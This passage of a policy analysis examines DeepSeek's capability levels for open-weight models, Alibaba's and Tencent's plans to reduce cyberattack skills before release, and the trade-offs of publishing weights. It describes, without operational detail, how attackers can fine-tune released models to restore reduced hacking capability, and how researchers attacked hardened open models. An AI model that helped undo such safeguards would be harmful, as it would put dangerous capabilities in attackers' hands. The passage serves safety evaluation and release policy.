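| Amazon's own software tasks | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 58.6 | 65.4 | Claude Opus 5.5, 85.3 | L2 |

Ergo's level changes from one coding benchmark to another, so a model's level would depend heavily on which tests DeepSeek chose for each domain. On FrontierSWE v2, a lead of only 1.3 points over GLM 5.3 moves Ergo from L1 to L2. Amazon ran Ergo's test itself but took GLM 5.3's score from an independent leaderboard, and a difference in how the two ran the test could easily explain the gap. A cautious developer would assign a model this close to a boundary to the higher level.

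Kimi K3.1 Pro's level under DeepSeek's policy depends on the benchmark and on which closed models it is compared with. It beats every closed model on DeepSWE, so it would be L3 there. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, it scores higher than GPT-6 Astra (58.3) but lower than Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. There it would be L2 if DeepSeek compares models with the best frontier model, and L3 if matching any leading closed model is enough. The policy would be easier to apply consistently if DeepSeek named its reference models and the date it chose them.

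When the best open-weight model matches or beats the best closed one, as it does on DeepSWE, no new model can fall into L2. A new model is either weaker than the best open-weight model and needs only a standard assessment, or it is at L3 and faces the strictest conditions. A one-point difference could decide which.

Muse Spark Open and Mistral Large 4 score below Kimi K3.1 Pro on every benchmark in Amazon's comparison, so they would be L1 throughout by today's standards. They could still be dangerous, because general benchmarks can miss a strength in biology or hacking. The scores also don't reflect speed or cost, and an attacker who needs thousands of attempts might prefer a faster, cheaper model even if it is less capable. On Amazon's software tasks, Ergo averages 14.3 minutes and $1.41 per task, compared with 21.7 minutes and $1.58 for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

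### Reducing dangerous capabilities before release

观察者网 reports that Alibaba and Tencent, two Chinese technology companies that publish model weights, recently announced that they will take measures to reduce the cyberattack capabilities of their advanced models. The measures are meant to limit the security risks of publishing the weights.

This would move developers from a safeguard claim to a capability claim, which is better for an open-weight model if the skills are also hard to put back.

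Hacking ability may be hard to reduce, because a model that can read a large program, notice a mistake and write code to test it has most of what it needs to find a security flaw. Most of gpt-oss's failures on hacking tasks had little to do with security, so a newer model with better general skills might do well on the same tasks even if it was trained on less material about hacking.

Filtering could still remove some specialized knowledge, such as how to exploit a particular type of industrial equipment. But the filtering experiments mostly concerned biology and medicine, so they are weak evidence about hacking skills that a model also learns from ordinary programming.

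To support the claim, Alibaba and Tencent would have to measure how much of the reduction survives an attack. Let *m₀* be the model's hacking score before the reduction, *m_r* its score at release, and *m_a* its score after an attacker has trained it on hacking. The share of the reduction that survives is:

> (m₀ − m_a) / (m₀ − m_r)

Suppose a developer reduces a model's score on a test of dangerous capability from 50 to 20, and an attacker then raises it to 44. Only 6 points of the 30-point reduction remain, or 20%. If the danger threshold is 30, the released model passes the test but the attacker's version fails. The developer should report the score after the attack, along with the attacker's training data and budget.

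The same test would matter if DeepSeek removed dangerous capabilities from a model so that it could be released. A reduction that an attacker could later reverse might still move the model from L3 to L1, where it would no longer need a red-line analysis.

Even a lasting reduction in hacking skills would hinder defenders, who use many of the same skills to find and fix flaws. Alibaba or Tencent could publish a version with reduced hacking skills and keep the full version on its own servers for vetted security teams. The company would then need a capability claim for the published version, along with safeguards against misuse of the hosted version and good security around its weights.

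### The case for open weights

DeepSeek argues that openness is not itself a risk. It says open weights speed up research and economic innovation, let outsiders inspect how a model behaves, and keep data under the user's control. It also says people can customize open models to strengthen their own defenses and depend less on any one provider. According to ChinaTechNews, DeepSeek's policy gives weight to security teams that need to run models locally and to researchers who build new safety tools. Amazon, like DeepSeek, emphasizes control and customization.

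Some of these benefits require a copy of the weights, while narrower access could provide others.

| Benefit | What the user needs | Whether narrower access could provide it |
|---|---|---|
| Checking how the model behaves | Sending prompts | Yes, through a hosted service |
| Studying how it works inside | Reading the weights and internal activations | Yes, for researchers the developer approves |
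| Adapting it to a particular job | Fine-tuning | Often, if the user can send training data to a provider |
| Keeping data on the user's own machines | Running the model locally | Not through an ordinary hosted service |
| Defending computer systems | Usually prompts, and sometimes local use | Yes, for defenders who pass vetting and can work online |
| Continuing to use the model if its provider withdraws it | Keeping a copy | No |

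The argument that open weights allow outside inspection is strong, because much of what is known about tamper resistance comes from open-weight models. Hossain and colleagues attacked 21 of them without needing the developers' permission, and other researchers retested hardened models after the models' developers had reported good results. Approved researchers might be able to do similar work on a closed model, but the company would choose who took part and how much time they had.

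Local control matters most to users who can't send their data elsewhere, such as a hospital with confidential records or a security team on an isolated network. Fine-tuning through a provider could give them a customized model, but they would still have to trust the provider with their data.

Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 in June also strengthened the argument about dependence on one provider, because it cut off customers who had done nothing wrong. An organization running a downloaded model could have kept working because nobody can withdraw the model, but that also makes a mistaken release permanent.

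For defenders, the choice between open weights and vetted access is closer. A small hospital or a foreign security team may be unable to join a program such as Project Glasswing. Open weights would reach them, but would reach attackers at the same time. Whether defenders gain more depends partly on how quickly they can fix the flaws they find, and on whether they get the model before attackers do. The argument that open weights help defenders is weaker for biological weapons, because a model can't distribute vaccines or improve a hospital's ventilation.

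Only benefits that narrower access can't provide justify publishing weights instead of offering a hosted service. Because these benefits come from weight access, developers should compare them with the harm attackers could do with the same access. A developer that cites local control and customization as reasons for release but tests safety only with prompts is comparing the benefits of weight access with the risks of prompt access.
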